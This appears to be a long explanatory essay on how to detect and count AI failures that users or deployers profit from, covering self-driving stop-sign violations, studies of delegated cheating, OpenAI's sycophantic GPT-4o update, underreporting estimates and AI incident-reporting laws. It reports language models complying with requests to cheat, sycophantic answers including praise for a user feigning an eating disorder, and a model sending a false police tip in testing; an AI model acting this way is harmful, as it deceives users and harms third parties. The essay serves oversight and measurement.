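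A pedestrian can complain to the agency too, but usually cannot tell whether a person or the software was driving. An inspector can avoid this problem by having the software drive test cars past a fixed set of stop signs and speed limits after every update, and recording the share of stop signs at which the car stops fully. Tesla could calculate the same share from its cars' records, if those are detailed enough. Crash statistics cannot replace this measurement, because even an accurate crash rate would leave out every illegal manoeuvre that ended without a crash. Senator Markey's office (2026) also told NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation, that Tesla's claims of superior safety rest on weak and misleading analysis.

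Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, and an inspector should measure how many to help judge how much danger the software adds. The manoeuvre is still illegal even if it is common, and a single update can change the behaviour of millions of cars overnight.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A driver who selects a faster setting does not have to tell the car to break the law. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether giving instructions this indirectly makes people more willing to cheat, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

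Many of the studies used a game in which a participant sees a die roll and reports the result, and higher reported numbers earn more money. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it and told it how to behave by writing a rule for each number on the die, choosing examples of honest or dishonest reporting for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

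About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules for a machine to report them. Among those who instead set a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full accuracy. A person who turns the dial towards profit can get the machine to lie without having to write out the lie, as they would in a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".

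In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. When the instructions asked for full cheating in the die game, the models complied 93 per cent of the time and the people 42 per cent. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. A prohibition on the specific act reduced cheating more than a general reminder to be honest, though it usually didn't stop all of it.

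The money at stake in the die game was small and came from the researchers. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The result about people is more likely to last, because it depends on how the machine takes instructions rather than on how capable it is.

These experiments imply that replacing an employee with a model can remove a witness. A clerk whose manager asks for false figures may refuse and may later report the request, whereas a model that complies leaves only a record that the manager's company controls. The experiments also imply that tests should include vague requests. A tester who asks a tax assistant to invent a deduction will probably see a refusal, but "get me the biggest refund you can" is closer to what a real customer would write and may produce the same false deduction.

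### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's checks.

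Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. El and Zou's experiment had rewarded popularity in a similar way.

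The checks before release then relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to flattery, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified flattery. OpenAI chose to go by users' approval rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

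OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted in a 2025 post of the same title on its community forum, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

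Complaints helped in this case. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users objected to ChatGPT's flattery, and describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. The model replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Praise this crude is easy to notice and to mock. A smaller increase in flattery, spread over months, might have raised approval without anyone complaining publicly.

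OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to block releases matters most, because OpenAI overruled the warning it had in April.

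### How approval can rise as answers get worse

An invented example shows how ratings can reward flattery. Suppose 1,000 users each state a belief and ask a model whether they are right. Of these users, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. They approve of 90 per cent of the answers that agree with them and 50 per cent of those that don't. An update then makes the model agree more often.

| | Before the update | After the update |
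|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are right | 665 of 700 | 693 of 700 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 120 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Correct answers | 845 | 753 |
| Answers users approve of | 814 | 873 |
| Answers that contradict the user | 215 | 67 |

Approval rises by about six percentage points while accuracy falls by about nine. If the only people who complain are those the model contradicts, the number of possible complainants falls by more than two-thirds. The model's decline therefore improves both of the usual measures, approval and complaints.

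Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that was more willing to disagree.

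People who talked to the flattering model were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Participants considered the two versions about equally objective, so most of those who were flattered apparently took the flattery for impartial advice.

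The experiment measured what people said they would do soon after the conversation, not whether they later apologised or lost a friend. But because participants were randomly assigned to a model, it is strong evidence that the flattery itself caused the differences. It also shows that one answer can harm two people, since the user and the friend may both lose the friendship, and the friend was not in the conversation to give the other side.

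### Checks that do not rely on users' approval

An inspector can start by choosing a standard that the user did not set, such as the consent of the person shown in an altered photo, or traffic law for a car. Advice is harder to judge because few quarrels have an official answer. Cheng and colleagues used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and selected cases in which readers had agreed that the poster was at fault. Readers can be wrong too, but they gain nothing by pleasing the poster. The models sided with the poster in about half of these cases.

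The inspector should also test from the position of the person harmed. The Reuters journalists did this with their own photos, which let them study requests made without consent while harming nobody.

| Failure | What the user likes | Standard the user did not set | Test from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised photo | Getting the picture | Consent of the person shown | Volunteers submit photos of themselves and say they did not consent |
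| Rolling stop | A faster journey | The law on stop signs | Film the car from the pavement |
| Overstated tax deduction | A smaller bill | Tax law | A tax inspector reviews the return |
| Flattering advice | Hearing that they are right | Verdicts of people with no stake | Give the model the other person's account |

The last test works well for arguments. The inspector writes up the same dispute from each person's point of view, keeping the facts the same, and asks the model each time who was more at fault. A model that judges the dispute itself should name the same person both times. If it sides with the narrator in 80 per cent of accounts on each side, it must have sided with both people in at least 60 per cent of disputes (0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6). The inspector can establish this without deciding who was right.

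When approval rises after an update, the developer should inspect the model's answers. It can give the old and new versions the same sample of real questions and have graders score the answers against the chosen standard, without knowing which version wrote them. The sample should include extra questions on topics where approval rose most and on topics where a mistake would suit the user. Many rises will be real improvements, so the inspection need not delay a release for long.

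| Change in approval | Change in independent score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The model has improved |
| Up | Down | Users like a failure |
| Down | Up | The model has become more accurate but less welcome, or its tone has worsened |
| Down | Down | The model has become worse, and complaints will probably reveal it |

Only the developer or deployer has the approval figures. An outsider can still ask the public version of the model the same questions every week and look for sudden changes in its answers. Some of the questions should stay secret, as should a regulator's search terms for Meta's Ad Library.

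### When users want the behaviour

This approach may seem to put an inspector's taste above users' choices. Adults are entitled to encouragement, rude jokes and bad advice, and a company that corrects them for their own good can easily become overbearing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they missed it, and some of them had surely thought about what they wanted. The company soon made it available again to paying subscribers.

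The objection is weak when someone other than the user bears the harm. A user's enjoyment of an altered photo doesn't mean the person in it consented, and a driver cannot accept a risk on behalf of a pedestrian. The law may still have to distinguish, for example, satire of a politician from abuse.

The argument for respecting users' choices is much stronger when the user alone bears the harm. A flattering birthday speech is not a failure if the user asked for one, because they know what they are getting. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment mistook flattery for a fair opinion. One way to respect users' choices is therefore to inform them and ask again. The developer could show a sample of users a flattering answer and a franker one, explain the difference, and ask which they would want in future. It could also ask some users a month later whether the advice had helped.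 If informed users still prefer the flattering version, the developer could offer it as a clearly described setting.

Graders should count wrongful disagreement as well as wrongful agreement, because a model trained only to avoid flattery might contradict people who are right. In the example above, the older version contradicted 35 of the 700 users who were right. An update that cut wrongful agreement by contradicting everybody would contradict all 700.

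## Estimating how much goes unreported

A count of reports means little without the reporting rate, the share of incidents that somebody reports. Estimating that rate requires a second count of the same incidents that doesn't depend on reports. Health researchers have done this for decades, and they find low rates even where most of the people involved want the harm to stop.

### Drugs, hospitals and AI medical devices

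Doctors can report suspected side effects of a drug to an official scheme. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects found by intensive monitoring of patients. In the median study, 94 per cent of the side effects had not reached the scheme. For the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

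Even serious side effects mostly went unreported. In general practice, the unreported share was 95 per cent for all side effects and 80 per cent for more serious ones, but in hospitals it stayed at 95 per cent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction. The national scheme received reports of 4 per cent of the 674 episodes over six years.

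A reporting rate also depends on the quality of the second count. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British side-effect reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0 to 130 per cent of the number in the records. A figure above 100 per cent means the hospital records were also incomplete, or the two sources defined the reaction differently.

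Hospitals do somewhat better at recording harm to their own patients. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the HHS Office of Inspector General took harmful events it had already identified in a national sample of Medicare patients and asked the hospitals for their incident reports. The reporting systems had captured about 14 per cent of these events. Another 61 per cent were events that staff did not consider reportable, and the remaining 25 per cent were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Most of the missing reports therefore came from a narrow idea of what counts as harm, which a promise of anonymity would not change.

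The watchdog repeated the exercise in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35 per cent, and missed 49 per cent. The watchdog could not classify the rest. The later study also counted harm that hospitals found in ways other than staff reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40 per cent. Much of the rise from 14 per cent may come from this broader count, so it does not show that staff now report more.

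Nobody has made a comparable second count for AI medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two types of product, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them. (Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports. Their own breakdown contradicts this, since the four largest product types account for only 776 reports, or 82 per cent.)

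The other devices may be safer, or their makers may report less. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers with the most reports may be more diligent about reporting. MAUDE data cannot show which is true because they do not include how often each device is used. MAUDE is also poorly suited to finding errors that appear only across many patients. Suppose a device predicts an 80 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have the disease. The device greatly overestimates the risk, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, so individual patients and doctors have nothing to report.

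### Weedkiller and diesel trucks

Some products benefit the buyer but harm other people. One example is dicamba, a weedkiller that US farmers have sprayed over soybeans and cotton bred to survive it. Its spray or vapour can drift onto neighbouring land and damage ordinary soybeans, vegetables, orchards and gardens. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received 3,461 reports of such damage in 2021, according to No-Till Farmer.

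EPA's *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* estimates that the agency had received about one report for every 25 incidents that farmers described in a 2018 US Department of Agriculture survey. Multiplying the 2021 reports by 25 would give about 87,000 incidents, but that is only a rough guide because the reports came from several sources, some may describe the same incident, and the ratio may have changed since 2018.

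Another survey covered fruit and vegetable growers and other specialty farmers in the Midwest. According to EPA's web page, 6 per cent of growers reported incidents when they found weedkiller damage, but according to No-Till Farmer, 6 per cent reported every incident. If No-Till Farmer is right, the share of incidents reported could be much higher than 6 per cent, because a grower who reported four incidents out of five would not be counted. The survey also covered damage from other weedkillers.

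The growers' reasons for silence included fear of bad relations with neighbours, no benefit from reporting, weak penalties for the offender and not knowing where the drift had come from. In the condition for when a witness reports, a quarrel with a neighbour raises c, what the witness loses by reporting, and the other reasons mostly lower q, the chance that a report leads to a fix. EPA (2021) adds that state officials had heard threats of physical harm against neighbours, and that these officials felt farmers had given up on them. Some states received fewer reports in 2021 than before, and officials in several of them suspected people had stopped reporting.

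Some owners of diesel pickup trucks remove the emission controls to get more power or better mileage. The workshop profits too, while other people breathe the exhaust. Few of these owners will report it, because they know what they are buying, unlike the Volkswagen drivers whose cars the manufacturer had secretly rigged.

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 pickups in about ten years, or around 15 per cent of the diesel trucks originally sold with them. The report invites tips from the public, but its estimate did not depend on them. Investigators used sales records for the illegal devices, inspections and interviews, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. According to DieselNet (2020), this was apparently the first attempt in any country to measure such tampering.

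EPA warns that its figure of 15 per cent covers only the cases it investigated and is not an estimate of how common tampering is. A member of its enforcement staff later suggested that the true share could be as high as 40 per cent, according to an EPA podcast (2023). The higher figure allows for sellers EPA has not identified, but it also includes other kinds of truck and controls that owners had only partly removed, so the two figures differ partly because of their definitions.

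A count based on investigations also depends on how many are carried out. The US Justice Department has since ended criminal cases over removed controls, though civil cases continue, according to Newswav's *DOJ ends its crackdown on drivers who remove diesel emissions controls*. If prosecutors find fewer tampered trucks from now on, it won't mean fewer are on the road.

| Harm | Share reported or captured | Second count |
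|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | About 6% in the median study | Intensive monitoring of patients |
| Harm to US hospital patients | 14% in the 2012 study | Events identified by federal inspectors |
| Dicamba damage | About 4% | Government survey of farmers |
| Diesel trucks without emission controls | Unknown | Sales records, inspections and interviews, with no count of complaints to compare |

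These estimates do not show that people report less when buyers gain. The difference between 4 and 6 per cent is small compared with the spread among the drug studies, and farmers answering a survey may count damage that a trained inspector would not. The dicamba figure mostly measures underreporting by victims, who gain nothing from the drift. Truck tampering is closer to a failure that customers profit from, because the people who know most about it are the ones who paid for it. There is good reason to expect that very little of it is reported, but nobody has measured the reporting rate, and it cannot be calculated from EPA's estimate.

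### How AI incident databases gather cases

The two main public databases of AI incidents gather their news reports in different ways. At the AI Incident Database, a contributor typically reads an article about an incident and submits it, and an editor decides whether it describes a distinct event. A few contributors also search by keyword or use translation software to find cases in other languages. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The interests of a few volunteers can therefore affect what the database contains.

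The OECD's monitor is more automated. It takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. In 2026 it held 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as the AI Incident Database, but some are duplicates. The software groups articles within a four-day period, so a follow-up story published a week later may become a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends.

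Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and articles about trends.

The databases over-represent dramatic events most when a failure obviously involves AI and the victim speaks English and can attract attention. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is very likely to appear. The databases under-represent harm that is slow or widely spread, harm to poor or remote communities, and harm in organisations that keep few records or have reasons not to disclose them. Many profitable failures are of these kinds. Coverage of failures that come to light through lawsuits or academic studies is somewhere in between. A database can therefore count one chatbot case several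 times and miss thousands of wrongly refused insurance claims.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies could fill some of these gaps but rarely do, partly because they fear lawsuits. Many companies instead keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws. An inspector who asks for "incidents" may receive nothing, so inspectors should ask for these records by name.

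### Separating harm, exposure and reporting

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. It connects the number of reports to the amount of harm:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

In the invented example below, a deployer's model makes decisions about customers, and some of the decisions are harmful.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
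| Share that are harmful (harm rate) | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful decisions | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Reporting rate | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Reports | 60 | 30 |

Reports fall by half while harmful decisions triple, so a regulator who saw only the last row would think the model had improved.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these quantities. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and the period covered. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and places each estimate in one of four tiers, based on the evidence for it.

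| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the figure directly from an authoritative source | A reliable, relevant count exists, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | No single source is complete, but several together support an estimate |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Public figures do not support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Decline to estimate | Experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

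Self-driving cars are a fairly easy case. US companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, which is tier 1 evidence because the law requires the reports. Mengesha and colleagues used industry figures to estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, which is tier 2 evidence. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. We can be no more confident in these rates than in the mileage estimates, which are the weaker evidence.

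Deliberate attacks are much harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies or in deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported.

Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If people report 1 per cent of incidents in both years, twice as many reports still means twice as many incidents. Assuming a constant reporting rate is risky for profitable failures, because the rate can change along with the failure. In the invented example, it fell to a sixth of its earlier level. That could happen if the deployer made its complaints page harder to find, or if the model began making more of the errors that customers like.

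### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm means the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source counts such conversations directly, so the estimates are tier 2.

They estimated the number of people in the United States who use any AI chatbot weekly from ChatGPT's published user numbers, the share of its users who live in the country, and its share of visits to AI chatbots. The estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

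The estimate of harm uses the fall in undesirable answers that OpenAI's grades imply, from 60 to 8 per cent, with a rate of 20 per cent for August and September 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so total harm increased but the average risk per conversation fell, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". (They print the last calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which inverts the fraction, but their conclusion is correct.) When they allowed for uncertainty in the four estimates, the mitigating pattern had a probability of about 59 per cent. There was a 10 per cent chance that the risk per conversation had risen, and in the remaining cases the trend was too unclear to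 classify.

The totals are probably too high. OpenAI's grades come from conversations it described as "challenging", and models are likely to do better in easier ones. The calculation also treats all chatbots as though they behaved like ChatGPT, and applies a percentage published in October 2025 to the whole of 2024.

The fall in the harmful share from 60 to 33 per cent also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grades of its own product, and OpenAI gains from favourable grades. Better user numbers would barely change the result, because both rows of totals use the same user numbers, which cancel out when one row is divided by the other.

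Even so, the estimate is far more informative than the incident databases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues processed them with software, which put the number of harms between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that, one of them about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

### Estimating a total from two databases

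When two databases collect incidents independently, the overlap between them can help estimate how many both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose database A contains 60 incidents, database B contains 40, and 12 appear in both. B has found 12 of A's 60 incidents, or 20 per cent. If B finds 20 per cent of all incidents, its 40 incidents are 20 per cent of the total, which must be 200:

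60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two databases together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 are missing from both. Because only 12 incidents appear in both, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 140 to 350.

The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database makes it no more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose 200 incidents occurred, the press covered 100 of them, and both databases rely only on the press. Database A includes 60 of the 100 and database B includes 40. If the two selections are independent, about 24 incidents will appear in both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number the press covered and only half the true total. Famous cases are especially likely to appear in both databases, which increases the overlap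 and lowers the estimate further.

Incidents that nobody reports do not affect the calculation. If there were another 10,000 of them, the databases would still contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 200. When customers profit from a failure, these may be most of the incidents.

Poor record-keeping can also make the estimate too high. If 10 of B's 40 entries are duplicates, the correct calculation is 60 × 30 / 12 = 150. Missing a match between the two lists also inflates the total, because it makes the overlap too small. An analyst should therefore remove duplicates and match the entries by hand before using the formula.

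Medical devices provide a real example. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. They found 16 devices in both sources, 36 only in MAUDE and 25 only in the European notices, for totals of 52 in MAUDE and 41 in the notices. The formula gives 52 × 41 / 16, or about 133 devices with a reportable problem, compared with the 77 found in at least one source.

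The true number is probably higher, since a maker that reports problems carefully in America is likely to do so in Europe too. Of the 43 devices that makers had recalled in the United States, 22 appeared in neither database. Some makers may have found the fault before anybody complained, but a search of both databases would still have missed about half of the devices with a problem serious enough for a recall.

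### Estimating a total from a random sample

A random sample of a model's outputs can include failures that nobody noticed or wanted to report. In the earlier example, the deployer's model made 2 million decisions in its second year. If an inspector draws 400 of them at random and experts judge 12 harmful, the estimated share of harmful decisions is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent.

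| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share | 1.7% | 3% | 5.2% |
| Harmful decisions out of 2 million | About 34,000 | 60,000 | About 103,000 |
| Reporting rate, given 30 reports | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The best estimate of the reporting rate is 30 / 60,000, or 0.05 per cent, which is one report for every 2,000 harmful decisions. The sample is small and the interval is wide, but even at its low end more than 99.9 per cent of the harmful decisions went unreported. The inspector can therefore conclude that complaints are not working without a precise figure.

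The 30 reports must concern the same kind of harm and the same year as the sample, and the inspector should count repeated complaints about one decision only once. The experts' mistakes matter more because harmful decisions are rare. If the experts wrongly judge 1 per cent of acceptable decisions harmful, about 4 of the 12 decisions they judged harmful were acceptable, and the estimate falls from 60,000 to about 40,000. A second group of experts should therefore review every decision the first group judged harmful and some of those it judged acceptable.

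If a sample of 400 decisions contained no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or 15,000 decisions out of 2 million. Detecting a very rare but serious harm requires a much larger sample, or one that concentrates on the decisions where the harm is most likely.

### What a low count can show

Thirty confirmed reports show that at least 30 incidents happened. The total would be 600 if 5 per cent of incidents were reported, or 60,000 if 0.05 per cent were, so the number of reports alone cannot show that a model is safe.

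A low count of complaints is reassuring when separate evidence shows that people usually report the failure. An inspector can get that evidence as the HHS Office of Inspector General did with hospitals, by starting with known cases of harm and checking whether each was reported. If a sample turns up 60 harmful outputs and the deployer had already received complaints about 30 of them, the reporting rate is about half, and a low count probably means little harm. If the deployer had received none, the inspector should ask whether anyone saw the failures, recognised them and thought them worth reporting.

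This evidence applies only to the failure that the inspector traced. A good reporting rate for errors that raise customers' tax bills, for example, cannot be used for errors that lower them.

A falling count has to be interpreted with the same care. Volunteers for Audubon Arkansas, a conservation group, submitted 243 records of possible weedkiller damage in 2019 and only 21 in 2021. But the number of volunteers and their resources had changed, and EPA concluded that the figures could not show a trend. All 21 records from 2021 showed probable damage, and volunteers still found it at the places they revisited.

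The number of reports is also a poor measure of how serious a failure is. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a system that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. Both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the people meant to receive them.

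## Using legal duties to report

A law can require a company to report failures it would rather keep quiet about. In the condition for when a witness reports, such a law raises F, the penalty for silence, but this has little effect when d, the chance of discovery, is low. The new AI reporting laws are also narrow and don't cover most failures that customers profit from.

### Who must report, and to whom

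The EU's AI Act places its reporting duties mainly on the "provider". This is the company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that builds a claims tool on another company's model is the provider of that tool. An insurer that commissions a tool for its own use is both the provider and the deployer.

The Act's most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The European Union's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority that checks products on the market. The provider must report within 15 days of when it or the deployer learns of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if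 the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is part of a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance and published a draft that September. The draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, according to Hunton, another law firm.

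Article 26(5) of the Act also requires deployers that identify a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the distributor and the national authority (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026).

These duties will have little effect for some time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 26 and the rules that define high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, but it probably covers almost nothing until the definitions take effect. Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private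 business could therefore buy a tool in 2027 and run it for years without a duty to report.

A separate rule, Article 55, has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

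Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, signatories report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also watch the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report. When a deployer profits from a failure, this last commitment is the most useful, because it lets the people harmed reach the developer without going through the deployer.

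Three US states have laws for developers of "frontier" models, which take exceptional amounts of computing power to train. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if the developer was not testing for that behaviour and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A report has to include little more than the date and a short summary.

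California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). California can fine companies with more than $500 million in revenue up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

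No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour, but the White House began building a reporting process in October 2026. Its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and find the root cause of an incident before restarting a system.

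| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom and how fast | Largest penalty | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Provider, then distributor and national authority, immediately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
| AI Act, Article 73, in practice from the same dates | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National authority or, for some systems, the AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | Set by each country; for systems the AI Office supervises, €15 million or 3% | No |
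| AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Developer of a very powerful general-purpose model | Serious incident | AI Office, without undue delay | €15 million or 3% | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Serious incident | AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | None of its own | No |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State emergency office, in 15 days or 24 hours | $1 million per violation | Only yearly, anonymised totals |
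| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | New state AI office, in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only the office's yearly report |
| US federal process, since October 2026 | AI developers | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | Federal officials, "immediately" | None set | Not settled |

Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't start if the company never checks its model's errors. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but the report would probably have been on time under a rule that allowed 15 days from discovery.

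### Three profitable failures

Suppose a contractor decides which patients in an EU country receive publicly funded nursing care and keeps any money it does not spend. Its AI tool wrongly refuses patients from one ethnic minority more often than other patients. From December 2027, a new tool like this would very likely count as high-risk, because the EU AI Act's list includes systems that decide who receives essential public services. Ethnic discrimination can breach laws that protect fundamental rights, so the refusals could be a serious incident. If they were, the tool's maker would have to report them under Article 73 and the contractor under Article 26(5). But the contractor profits from each refusal and the maker depends on the contractor's fees, so the law would rely on reports from two companies that benefit from the failure.

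Small changes to the example could remove even that duty. If the tool refused too many patients of every background, there might be no discrimination, and the authority would have to show serious harm to somebody's health. If a private health insurer used the tool to screen claims, it might not be high-risk, because the Act's list covers how insurers assess and price risk but not how they handle claims. In the United States, none of the three state laws would apply, since nobody lost control of a model or stole one.

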